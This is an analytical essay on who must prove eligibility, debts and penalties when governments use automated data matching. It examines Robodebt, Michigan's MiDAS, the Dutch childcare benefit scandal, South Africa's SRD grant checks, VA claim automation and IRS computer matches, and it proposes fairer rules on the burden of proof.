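A later version of the scheme added a human decision-maker, but this changed little, as Deanna Amato's case shows. In the 2012 financial year, she received a student allowance called Austudy and also worked for a café company. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed on her behalf, describe the instructions given to the compliance officer who decided whether she had a debt. The officer could treat averaged tax data as "suitable information", but not Amato's own fortnightly reports unless the department had previously verified them. The instructions therefore excluded the only evidence on file of what she earned in the relevant fortnights.

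The department wrote to an address Amato had left about three years earlier. A second letter came back marked "return to sender", and she didn't answer two phone calls. An officer recorded that "because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". In March 2018 the department demanded $3,215.38, including a penalty of $291.10, and in September it took her tax refund of $1,709.87. She first heard of the debt in January 2019.

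After she sued, the department finally used its powers to get records from her employer and her bank. They showed an overpayment of $1.48, but also that the department had underpaid her by $485.16 overall. These figures come from a statement of facts that both sides had agreed to, although the submissions themselves argue one side of the case.

In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the order of Justice Davies, who found "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned her income evenly. Because both sides consented to the order, the judge didn't have to decide a dispute over the burden of proof. The order is good authority that an average alone can't establish a debt, but it is much less help to someone like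 Chaplin, who did under-report his income.

The government then stopped raising debts solely from averaged income and promised to refund the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) later found, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, that the scheme didn't calculate income as the Social Security Act required, that its results were often inaccurate, and that its demands caused suffering. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people and identifies three legal errors: using average income in place of actual income, reversing the burden of proof, and applying the wrong standard of proof.

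The Royal Commission recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a statute expressly allows recovery, and that Parliament restore the six-year limit on recovery it repealed in 2016. None of the Commission's 57 recommendations is a rule about who must prove a debt. The Commissioner may have thought the existing law clear enough, but officials had run the scheme under that law for four years.

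Some of those officials knew of the legal problem. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who in 2017 reported that the scheme was lawful. It cleared four others. In all six cases it applied the *Briginshaw* approach, which Carney thought should also have protected the supposed debtors. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, partly because a criminal court couldn't admit what they had told investigators.

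### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

To prove fraud, an agency must show both that it overpaid someone and that the person intentionally said something false or left something out. Michigan's unemployment agency automatically concluded that people had done this intentionally.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), by a law professor who runs a legal clinic, describes the system, called MiDAS. The agency introduced it in 2013 at a cost of $47 million and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. MiDAS spread each person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who truthfully reported a week without work could appear to be hiding wages.

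When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched back six years, so many people had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency didn't write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If someone failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then stopped any current benefits and demanded repayment with penalties of up to 400 percent. Its letters didn't give the facts behind the finding and often went to an old address. Most people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had passed.

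Much of this description comes from a complaint that a federal appeals court quoted early in a lawsuit, when it had to assume the allegations were true. But the review of the results is hard to dismiss. The court attributes it to the state's Auditor General, while Gilman attributes it to the agency itself. Of more than 22,000 fraud findings reviewed, 93 percent involved no fraud, so the system's precision in identifying fraud was about 7 percent. Some people in the cases without fraud may still have been overpaid through honest mistakes.

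The lawsuits concerned notice and hearings more than the burden of proof. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed a due process claim against agency officials to proceed because people had a clearly established right to notice and a chance to respond before the state took their benefits. The same court ended the case against the officials in 2023. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution.

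These rulings affect the burden of proof indirectly. If the agency must first tell someone what she is accused of and give her a real opportunity to answer, it can't use a questionnaire she never saw as evidence against her. In 2017 the agency settled another case by agreeing that a person would review every fraud allegation.

### Why Dutch parents had to repay everything

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and set the final amount after the year ended. This made the burden of proof less clear than in Australia. A parent who had already paid the nursery would see a demand for repayment as a debt, but in law she was still establishing her entitlement, so she had to prove her costs.

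From 2013 the authority used an automated system to look for fraud. Gilman reports that the system associated low incomes and ethnic minorities with a higher risk, and that the authority processed data on dual nationality. As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations of fraud and demands for repayment, often of thousands of euros. They had to prove their innocence without being able to find out what was missing from their files. In 94 percent of cases, the government could not show wrongful intent.

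A risk score can explain why officials examined a particular family, but a small gap in that family's paperwork could cost it a whole year's benefit because of an all-or-nothing reading of the legislation. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading for years. In an invented example, a mother's childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers 75 percent, so she receives €9,000 and must pay €3,000 herself. If she can prove payments of only €11,500, she must repay the entire €9,000 under the all-or-nothing reading.

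The Council of State abandoned that reading in October 2019. It held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved, and had to consider whether full recovery would be disproportionate. In the example, the mother is then entitled to 75 percent of €11,500, or €8,625, and repays €375.

She still has to prove her costs, but she now loses €375 for a missing receipt instead of €9,000. A legislature that thinks parents should have to document their spending can protect them this way without shifting the burden of proof. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

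### Records, silence and standards

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the best records | Employers and banks, which the agency could compel to produce them | Employers, who knew which weeks the person had worked | Parents and childcare providers |
| What a missing answer led to | A debt based on the average, plus a 10 percent penalty | A finding of fraud, with penalties of up to 400 percent | Repayment of the whole year's benefit, until 2019 |
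| What the law required | A decision-maker satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a debt existed | Proof of intent | Proof by the parent of what she had paid |
| What was enough in practice | An average that nobody had contradicted | A mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire | Any gap in the parent's proof |

In terms of access to evidence, the Dutch rule is the easiest to defend, since a parent usually has a contract with the nursery and bank statements showing what she paid. Centrelink has the weakest case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people had to find payslips from years earlier, even though the department could have compelled others to produce the records.

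Silence can be evidence of an overpayment. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 27 percent of a program's flags are correct. A notice reaches everyone flagged, and 90 percent of the overpaid people ignore it, compared with 30 percent of the others. About 53 percent of those who stay silent were then overpaid, which just passes the ordinary civil standard but falls well short of clear and convincing evidence. If the notice reaches nobody, as when an agency posts it to a dormant account, everyone stays silent and the figure remains 27 percent.

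An agency that wants to treat a person's silence as evidence should therefore have to show that its request arrived, and should have some evidence of how often blameless people fail to reply. Many people who receive such a letter are frightened or confused by it. Payment can also be weak evidence that a person owes the money, because, as Carney observes, the most vulnerable often assume the agency must be right and start paying.

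Silence is even weaker evidence of intent. Someone may ignore a letter because she knows she was overpaid, but she may not have known it when she filled in the form.

### Reversing the assumption of fraud

Gilman argues that agencies now presume fraud and should presume instead that a claimant needs support. Two of her proposals bear most directly on the burden of proof. One is to stop using the word "fraud" in cases about possible overpayments, at least until a human adjudicator has found by a preponderance of the evidence that the claimant acted with intent. The other is to have a person make every decision about a possible overpayment, even when a computer flagged it.

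The other six would mostly reduce the number of false accusations. Agencies would simplify applications, write benefit rules in a form that computers can apply consistently, and test fraud systems before using them. Agencies and vendors would publish their false accusation rates. The law would set enforceable standards for matters such as accuracy and discrimination, and the people affected would help design the systems. Gilman would also make vendors pay the state a penalty when accusations lack merit. This seems to be one of her best ideas, because vendors can improve their programs but currently lose little when the programs are wrong.

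American food stamp rules already require clear and convincing evidence of intent, so a legislature that copied her fraud standard into that program would lower the standard of proof. But Gilman cites a Colorado study in which hearing officers applying the higher standard accepted very little as proof, such as a claimant's signature on a complex sixteen-page application. It would probably help more to keep the higher standard and specify what can't meet it by itself, including a data mismatch, an unanswered questionnaire or a signature on a long form.

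Amato's case shows the risk of relying on human decision-makers, since the officer who raised her debt was following instructions that ruled out her own account. Gilman says the people involved need expertise, discretion and supervision. They also need permission to conclude that the evidence doesn't establish a debt.

Agencies can reasonably reply that recipients must report their income, know when they worked and receive their own payslips. *McDonald* itself allows a tribunal to draw an unfavourable inference when someone fails to produce evidence about facts that she is especially able to know. An agency that had to trace every employer would have to abandon many small but genuine debts. Benefit fraud can also be very costly. Gilman accepts an official estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in American unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

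The pandemic losses give the agencies' argument little support. Gilman attributes most of this kind of fraud to organised criminals using stolen identities. They won't answer a letter about old payslips, and a demand may well go to the person whose identity they stole, so checking identities before paying is a better defence.

The argument about payslips is stronger, but it conflates a duty to report income with a duty to keep proof of it for years. Amato had reported her earnings every fortnight. Until late 2016 Centrelink's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months, while Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year. An agency can't fairly hold missing payslips against someone who followed its advice.

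An unfavourable inference would be fair under narrower conditions. The agency should have told the recipient, while it was paying her, which records to keep and for how long. Its request should reach her within that period and identify the fortnights in dispute. If she then refuses to produce payslips that she has or could easily get, a tribunal may reasonably infer that they show higher earnings than she reported. Once the period has passed, the agency should have to get the records from the employer or the bank, and if neither has them, the agency should lose the case. The café worker, whom nobody told to keep payslips for nine years, would therefore owe nothing based on a yearly total alone.

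## Proving eligibility when benefits are refused or cut

Unlike the café worker, someone applying for a benefit is asking for money that the state has never agreed to pay her, so she ordinarily loses if she can't show that she meets the conditions. Few people would object to the agency refusing her if she sent no payslips. The refusal is harder to defend if she sent them and the agency refused her because a computer found different information in a database.

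### What an applicant should have to prove

In *Lavine v. Milne* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New York rule that withheld Home Relief, the state's basic welfare payment, for 75 days from anyone who had quit a job in order to qualify for it. Officials had to assume that anyone who applied within 75 days of leaving work voluntarily had this motive, unless the applicant gave them evidence to the contrary. A lower court struck the rule down. It thought few people would give up a wage for such a small benefit (about $3.10 a day, plus an allowance for rent). It also thought an appeal was pointless, because the decision often came after the 75 days had passed.

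Justice White, writing for every justice who took part, reversed that decision. He reasoned that the rule did not shift the burden of proof, because applicants already have to prove every condition of eligibility, and an applicant who offers no evidence on a condition always loses. He accepted that the absence of a bad motive may be hard to prove. He was willing to assume that the rule hurt honest people far more than it saved the state, but he held that New York was entitled to make that choice.

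White added that New York seemed to have no incentive to refuse people wrongly, since it apparently had to pay successful appellants from the date they first applied. That is true only of refusals that people appeal. If an agency wrongly refuses 100 people and ten of them appeal and win, it keeps the money it owed the other 90.

*Lavine* decides only what the Constitution allows, so a legislature is free to give claimants more protection. Brodoff would make the agency prove its case even against a new applicant. She thought that none of the other remedies she considered, such as free lawyers, simpler forms and more active judges, dealt with the illness, language problems and lack of information that people bring to these hearings. Changing the burden of proof would also keep hearings quick and informal, but it would do less for people who never reach one. In her Washington State figures,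 only about 15 percent of the 11,722 requests made in a year led to a hearing.

A better rule for applications would probably divide the burden of proof. The applicant would prove ordinary facts about herself, such as age, rent and wages, because she has the documents. If the agency claims that something disqualifies her, such as a second job listed in a database, it would have to prove that the job exists and is hers. This rule works best for facts that leave records. New York could hardly ever have proved why someone left a job, so the rule would have made its 75-day penalty nearly useless. A legislature might reasonably leave the burden of proving motive with the applicant, who at least knows what hers was.

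### South Africa's bank checks

Under South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, a computer's finding has counted for more than anything an applicant could offer. According to the High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the government began paying R350 a month to unemployed adults in May 2020, to relieve hunger during the pandemic. More than 16 million people received the grant in its early stages. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asked their banks.

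From August 2021, people who appealed could not submit new evidence. In April 2022 the government made applications online only, cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350, and gave the bank check priority over the databases if they conflicted. It raised the limit to R624 in August 2022 after a legal challenge.

The bank check adds up the money that enters an applicant's account in a month. Suppose a woman with no income receives R900 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. Her bank correctly reports R900, which is above the limit, and SASSA refuses her. She needs a chance to explain what the money was for, but the online form gave her no way to upload her brother's explanation. She can't submit it on appeal either, because the rules exclude anything she didn't provide when she applied.

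Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69 percent in both months, so arithmetically the whole fall in approvals came from fewer applications. The lower income limit and the online form may have deterred many people from applying. The new regulations also covered only applications made from 1 April 2022, so earlier recipients apparently had to apply again, and some may not have done so yet. The steady approval rate does not rule out that the automated checks contributed to the fall, because both the people applying and the test they had to pass had changed.

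Better evidence of wrongful refusals comes from a 2021 report that the claimants relied on. In it, a South African research unit and a team from the National Treasury estimated that old employment data led SASSA to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, about 35 percent. The estimate predates the 2022 rules and concerns the databases, not the bank check, but both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable.

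Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations, and Judge Twala ruled almost entirely in their favour on 23 January 2025. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well as online. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money the person has a legal right to receive, so a gift from a brother counts as neither. He also declared the database and bank checks unconstitutional, and noted that SASSA had called the bank check "a blunt instrument" in its own reports. He declared the ban on new evidence in appeals unconstitutional too; the government had already conceded that the appeals were too narrow.

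His reasoning about the appeals is strong, but it is less clear that both checks had to be dropped. Without them, SASSA has only the applicant's declaration and her answers to a questionnaire, for a grant that goes to about 8 million people. The claimants had proposed instead that SASSA ignore the bank results until it had fixed their faults and reported to the court. That seems a better remedy, because a large deposit is a good reason to ask an applicant where the money came from, though it is unfair to count it against her when she can't answer.

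### Why the state appealed

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that the High Court had neglected the separation of powers by directing how the government spends its money. He said the changes the claimants wanted could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) gives the upper figure as R109 billion.

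Those sums depend on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, which Twala had also found too low, so they are a poor argument against letting people submit evidence. The Treasury made a more relevant argument in the High Court, that leaving loans and gifts out of "income" would cost up to R60 billion more a year. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied in August that a government that needs to limit the number of recipients should openly change who qualifies. This is a good answer, because if the country can't afford to pay everyone under the limit, Parliament or the minister can lower it and defend that choice in public. A faulty check also saves money, but it does so by refusing people who meet the conditions, and nobody has to justify which people are refused.

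The government's practical argument is more serious. SASSA's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, said that about 15 million people are on the system and that human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". Staff would need to examine only the disputed files, though he is surely right that they couldn't examine 15 million a month. Brickhill said that people lodge a million appeals a month, which would occupy about 1,000 full-time staff at ten minutes each. If each employee cost R500,000 a year (an invented figure), the bill would be a little over R500 million, or about 1.4 percent of what the grant costs at R370 a month for 8.5 million people. The number of appeals would probably rise once people could submit evidence, and some would take longer than ten minutes, so the true cost might be several times higher, though still a small part of the programme's cost.

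Van Eeden also said that people wrongly excluded by an outdated database can have their details corrected and appeal. That makes them responsible for maintaining the government's records, an idea that Twala had called absurd. Brickhill told the court that 99 percent of appeals fail. This figure is almost no evidence of how many of the original refusals were correct, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will nearly always give the same answer.

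The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and then reserved judgment. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is holding back a permanent basic income policy until the court decides.

### When a match stops the payments

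Someone who already receives a benefit should keep it when their eligibility is in doubt, but data matching can defeat that rule even if the agency formally bears the burden of proof.

In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Michigan denied food aid to anyone with an outstanding warrant for a serious crime. A program called the "fugitive felon interface" compared recipients' names with a police list of warrants. When it found a match, it closed the person's case and produced a notice that mentioned only a "criminal justice disqualification" and told them to contact the police. The agency had instructed its staff not to tell callers anything more.

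Walter Barry, a mentally disabled man who lived with his mother in Detroit, received $186 a month in food aid. In December 2012 the agency notified him that the aid would stop. His mother took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed in writing that he had no criminal record with them. At a hearing in January 2013 the agency couldn't establish any basis for the disqualification, so the judge restored his benefits. In May the warrant that had led to the disqualification was still on the police list, and a caseworker wrote that she "had to follow procedure and close the case again". The agency sent another notice in June, and Barry received his July payment only after he had sued.

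The police then discovered that Walter Barry's brother had given Walter's name when they arrested him about 25 years earlier. Barry won a second hearing that September because the agency had not proved that any warrant was for him. A year later an official phoned his mother to say that outstanding warrants disqualified him, and she took him to the police for the third time.

Barry won both hearings, so he has little reason to object to who bore the burden of persuasion. The practical burden was on his mother, who had to disprove the same match repeatedly because the judge's ruling did not stop the program from acting on it. An agency that loses a hearing should have to record the result in its system, so that the same match can't close the case again without new evidence.

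Donitha Copeland's experience supports dividing the conditions for applicants too. Someone had stolen her identity and written bad checks in Kalamazoo, where she had never been. The agency ended her food aid in February 2013 because of the resulting warrant, and refused her when she reapplied that month. She spent eight hours in jail in Kalamazoo before photographs showed that she wasn't the culprit. If the agency had to prove the warrant was hers to stop her payments, it would be strange to make her prove it wasn't when she reapplied.

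The appeals court ruled against Michigan for a more basic reason. Federal law disqualifies people who are fleeing justice and whom the police are actively seeking, and a warrant alone proves neither, so even a correct match was not enough. Michigan argued that mistakes in police records caused the real harm and that the plaintiffs should have corrected them. The court agreed with the trial judge that those records harmed the plaintiffs only when the agency used them to take away their food aid. This principle is useful for any agency that relies on another body's data. The ACLU of Michigan's *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* reports that the class action included about 20,000 people, who were owed an estimated $60 million in food aid.

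In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to stop child benefit, which a family can lose by moving abroad. If the records show that a mother left the country but not that she returned, she may have emigrated, or she may have come home by a route on which nobody recorded her, such as a flight to Dublin and a drive across the open border into Northern Ireland. Payroll and school records could often show which happened, and an agency that checks them first can clear many families without writing to them.

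Payments should continue while the agency checks eligibility. Under *Mathews*, the US Constitution doesn't always require this, but wrongly stopping payments usually does more harm than wrongly continuing them. At Barry's rate, two extra months of food aid for someone who turned out to be ineligible would have cost taxpayers $372, which is probably much less harmful than Barry going two months without food aid.

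### Automating grants but not refusals

Veterans' benefits in the United States follow a more generous rule. A claimant still has to support her claim, but under 38 U.S.C. 5107(b) she wins if the evidence for and against it is roughly balanced. This is much like the "true doubt" rule that miners and dock workers lost in *Greenwich Collieries*, except that Congress wrote this one into the statute.

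The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has combined this rule with a cautious form of automation. Since May 2020 a program has handled some claims from the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. It extracts data from scanned documents, such as the application and the death certificate, and applies fixed rules. If the claim satisfies them, the program can grant it, authorise payment and produce the letter without anyone at the department looking at the file. If it can't grant the claim, for example because a document is missing, it passes the file to staff, who gather more evidence and decide, so the program itself never refuses a claim.

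The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) tested how well this works. It estimated that the program granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. At least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. But the evidence supported the grant in most cases, and the auditors estimated that at least 2 percent of decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. They examined 160 claims in detail and found similar errors when they checked 20 more from the autumn of 2025.

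The figure of 8,000 overstates the problem because it includes trivial faults, such as internal summary sheets that listed information in the wrong order in about 6,500 decisions. More seriously, notices for at least 7,000 decisions left out findings in the survivor's favour, such as that the veteran's death was connected to his service. Officials who look at the claim later must accept such findings unless the findings were clearly mistaken, but a survivor who doesn't know about them may try to prove the same facts again.

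Some of the improper payments also hurt survivors, because the program set wrong start dates and failed to pay extra to some widows and widowers who needed a caregiver. A program that grants too little has in effect refused part of the claim. An agency that adopts this design should therefore refer a case to staff whenever the claimant might be entitled to more than the program can award.

The department could have found many of these faults earlier. An analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and officials closed the report the same month without changing anything. Their checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the program had followed its rules and reached the right result, and did not cover everything the law requires in a letter. The department has since agreed to revise the checklist.

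In 2022 Congress told the department to plan for automation that is not "end-to-end" and to keep staff responsible for approving claims. The audit's figures cast some doubt on that instruction, at least for grants. The estimated loss of at least $2.7 million, spread over 8,100 decisions, is about $333 each. Having staff check every grant would therefore save money only if each check cost less than that and caught the errors. The real loss is probably higher, because the estimate is a minimum and a wrong monthly payment continues until someone notices. Even so, staff time is likely to do more good on claims that the program could not grant.

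The audit covered only claims that the program granted, so it does not show how staff treated the others. The design could still fail if those claims wait for months, or if staff assume that something is wrong with any claim the program did not approve.

The next generation of tools may weaken the safeguard. Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that the department expects generative AI to do more of the work on disability claims, including "preliminary adjudication". If the system can issue a preliminary refusal, a busy official may simply adopt it. Thomas also warned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their results, which makes errors hard to detect. A written rule that the system may recommend only grants would keep the main advantage of the present design.

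The department also uses AI to look for thieves who redirect veterans' payments to their own bank accounts. Thomas says one or two in every 1,000 account changes are fraudulent. Suppose two are, and the model catches both but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest changes. It then flags about 12 people, ten of whom have only changed banks. The department sensibly refers these flags to investigators, because requiring each flagged veteran to prove his identity before his next payment would mostly delay money to honest people.

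### Who must act when the data are missing

Medicaid's new work requirement lets computers confirm that people qualify, but people must prove it themselves when the data have gaps. A federal law of July 2025 requires most adults who qualify through the programme's expansion to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, and states generally have to apply it by January 2027. A state must first check the data it can already get. If those data don't show that someone complied, the state sends her a notice, and she loses her health cover unless she proves within 30 days that she complied or was exempt.

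When a record is missing, therefore, an official has to follow it up in the veterans' system, while in Medicaid the patient has to. The difference matters because work records have large gaps. State wage databases typically show what an employer paid someone over three months, but not how many hours she worked each month. They usually omit cash jobs and self-employment. A woman who cleans houses for 25 hours a week easily meets the work requirement, but the computer can't distinguish her from someone who did no work. She may not answer the notice because she is ill or has moved, so her silence is poor evidence that she wasn't working.

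A state can reduce this risk without abandoning the requirement. It can list in its notice the months for which it found no record, and accept a signed statement naming a client or employer. Staff could then check a random sample of those statements. Some people would lie, and the state would pay for their care until it caught them. It would accept that cost knowingly and could estimate it from the sample.

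In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. The patient's doctor has to supply the medical records. It is fair to put this burden of production on the doctor, who holds the records, and a clinician must review any refusal. But the companies earn a share of the money they save, so Justice White's assurance in *Lavine* that nobody gains from a wrongful refusal doesn't apply to them. Medicare could remove much of this incentive by paying the companies nothing for refusals that rest only on a missing document, and by requiring them to tell the doctor exactly which document they need.

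## Proving a tax assessment or penalty

An agency that wants back a benefit it paid years ago should have to prove the debt, but tax law usually puts the burden on the taxpayer. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also demands money because two computer records don't match, and the taxpayer generally has to show that the demand is wrong.

### Why taxpayers have to disprove the bill

The usual authority for making U.S. taxpayers disprove a tax ruling is one sentence in the Supreme Court's *Welch v. Helvering* (1933). Thomas Welch had been an officer of a company that went bankrupt. He later paid some of its debts to strengthen his standing in a new business, and deducted the payments from his income. The tax commissioner refused the deduction. Justice Cardozo wrote that the commissioner's ruling had "the support of a presumption of correctness" and that Welch had to prove it wrong.

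Later judges explained the rule by the government's need to collect revenue quickly and to make people keep records. An ordinary presumption shifts only the burden of production, but here the taxpayer also bears the burden of persuasion. In *Carson v. United States of America* (1977), the Fifth Circuit called the presumption and the burden of persuasion "the opposite sides of a single coin". The record-keeping argument is strongest for a deduction like Welch's, since nobody knew more about those payments than he did. It is weaker when the IRS says a taxpayer received income and she denies it, because people don't keep records of payments that never came. In *Walker v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a case about illegal gambling, the court acknowledged that this makes the taxpayer prove a negative, but said she is usually in that position because she failed to keep business records.

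How much a taxpayer has to prove depends on whether she sues before or after paying. In the Tax Court, which hears disputes before payment, she only has to show that the IRS's figure is arbitrary and wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument in *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935) that a taxpayer must also establish the correct figure. If she pays first and sues for a refund, she has to prove both that the IRS's figure is wrong and what the correct figure is. A taxpayer who misses the Tax Court's deadline therefore has to pay before suing and then meet this heavier burden.

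### Assessments with no facts behind them

*United States v. Janis* (1976) set a limit on the presumption. Los Angeles police had seized a bookmaker's records under a defective warrant. The IRS used those records to calculate his average daily bets over five days, then multiplied that average by the 77 days police thought he had been operating. The Supreme Court said that a "naked" assessment, one with no foundation, is arbitrary, and that this assessment would be naked without the seized records. But it allowed the IRS to use the records and let the extrapolation from five days to 77 stand.

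The Fifth Circuit's *Portillo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991) applied the limit to a computer match. Ramon Portillo, a painting subcontractor in El Paso, reported receiving $10,800 from a contractor named Navarro in 1984. Navarro then told the IRS that he had paid Portillo $35,305, using Form 1099, on which businesses report payments to people who aren't employees. Navarro could produce checks for only $13,925 and said he had paid the rest in cash. Portillo admitted that he had overlooked $3,125, which brought his total to the amount of the checks. He no longer had his ledger because a thief had taken it from his truck. An IRS reviewer suggested looking at Navarro's tax return, but the agent replied that Portillo had to prove he hadn't received the money.

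Portillo first argued that matching two forms was not a "determination", so the notice was invalid. The court disagreed, because the IRS had considered information about his own return. But the court refused to presume that the notice was correct. The IRS had simply believed Navarro, when it could have checked his books or looked at Portillo's spending. The IRS could therefore start a case with only a match, but it needed more evidence to win once Portillo denied receiving the cash. Two years later the Fifth Circuit added that the government had not been justified in relying on such a notice.

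Portillo lost on his expenses. He had left his paint invoices with the shop, which mislaid eighteen weeks of them, and the court upheld both the refusal of $7,462 in deductions and a negligence penalty. It seems fair to make taxpayers prove their expenses but not the absence of income. Portillo could have kept the invoices himself, but he could not have had a receipt for cash that Navarro never paid him.

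The exception helps only people who deny the income. A couple later argued that a notice based on a bank's report of cancelled debt is always "naked", but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them because they had never specifically denied that the bank cancelled the debt.

### What Congress added

In 1996 Congress enacted a rule much like *Portillo*'s in section 6201(d) of the tax code. If a taxpayer reasonably disputes in court income that a third party reported, and has cooperated fully with the IRS, the IRS must produce "reasonable and probative information" beyond the report itself. This shifts only the burden of production, which a payer's bank record might satisfy.

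Section 7491, which dates from 1998, goes further. Under subsection (a), the IRS bears the burden of persuasion on a factual issue if the taxpayer offers credible evidence, has kept the records the law requires, can substantiate what she claimed, and has cooperated with reasonable requests. Larger companies can't use the rule. These conditions make it less generous than it sounds, because taxpayers who have lost their records may not qualify and those with complete records seldom need the burden shifted.

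Under subsection (b), if the IRS reconstructs an individual's income "solely through the use of statistical information on unrelated taxpayers", it has to prove that item, whether or not the taxpayer kept records or cooperated. Congress did not have machine learning in mind, but the rule suits a model that raises its estimate of a hairdresser's income because similar hairdressers earned more. Because of the word "solely", though, the rule might not cover a model that also uses her rent or card receipts, even if nearly all its inference comes from other people's data.

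Under subsection (c), the IRS bears the burden of production for any penalty on an individual. It must offer evidence that the penalty is appropriate, after which the taxpayer has to persuade the court that it isn't.

### Penalties that no official approved

A penalty implies fault and can harm a person outside the tax system, as when immigration officials treat a tax discrepancy as evidence of dishonesty. Section 6751(b) of the US Internal Revenue Code requires the supervisor of whoever first proposed a penalty to approve it in writing, but exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means".

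In *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court decided what that exemption covers. The Walquists left $1,215 of unemployment pay off their 2014 return and claimed an $87,648 deduction on the theory that US currency isn't lawful money. An IRS program detected the missing income and sent them a letter on 26 July 2017. When they didn't reply, on 30 August it issued a notice of deficiency (the formal demand that a taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court) for $13,832 in tax and a 20 percent penalty of $2,766. No IRS employee had reviewed the penalty.

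Judge Lauber held that the penalty needed no approval. Congress had required approval to stop agents from threatening penalties as bargaining chips, a concern that doesn't arise when a program imposes the penalty. The program had also applied a formula, which imposes the penalty when the understatement exceeds both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax, and he considered this a clear example of an automatic penalty.

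That reading of the words is convincing, but the missing review might have caught an error in this case. The program left out $6,466 of income that the couple's return had in effect reported, so it overstated the tax by $1,612 and the penalty by $322. The IRS's lawyers corrected this only after the Walquists petitioned the court. The couple lost on everything else and had to pay a further $12,500 for frivolous arguments. A taxpayer who faced the same error and ignored both letters would presumably have owed the overstated amount.

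Treasury regulations issued in December 2024 follow much the same approach. A penalty counts as automatic if a program generates the notice that proposes it. If the taxpayer's reply challenges the penalty or the underlying tax, and an employee considers the reply before the formal notice goes out, the exemption no longer applies and a supervisor must approve the penalty. People who don't reply therefore get the least review, including those who never received the notice proposing the penalty.

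The Tax Court has applied the exemption to penalties that depend on more than arithmetic. Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty* reproduces a ruling on section 6721(e), which penalises *intentional* disregard of the duty to file information returns. A program had imposed the penalty after the business failed to answer a letter, and the court treated it as automatically calculated. But a program that can calculate the amount of such a penalty can't calculate whether the disregard was intentional. Imposing the penalty after an unanswered letter is uncomfortably close to Michigan's practice of treating an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, although here the taxpayer can still contest intent in court.

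### One wrong form, from the computer to the Tax Court

Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator $1,800, but its clerk types $18,000 on the Form 1099. An IRS program finds $16,200 of apparently unreported income and proposes $5,400 in tax, plus a 20 percent penalty of $1,080. (The figures are invented.)

| Stage | What the IRS must produce | What she must produce | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
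| First letter | The proposed change and the reported income behind it | A denial, ideally with her invoice and bank statements | The program issues a notice of deficiency |
| Notice of deficiency | The tax year and the amount | A petition to the Tax Court, normally within 90 days | The tax becomes payable, and she has to pay before suing for a refund |
| Trial: the income | The publisher's form and, if she has reasonably disputed it and cooperated, further evidence of payment | Evidence that she received only $1,800 | She loses |
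| Trial: evenly balanced evidence | Enough to persuade the court, if she meets the conditions of section 7491(a) | Enough to persuade the court, if she doesn't | Whoever bears the burden loses |
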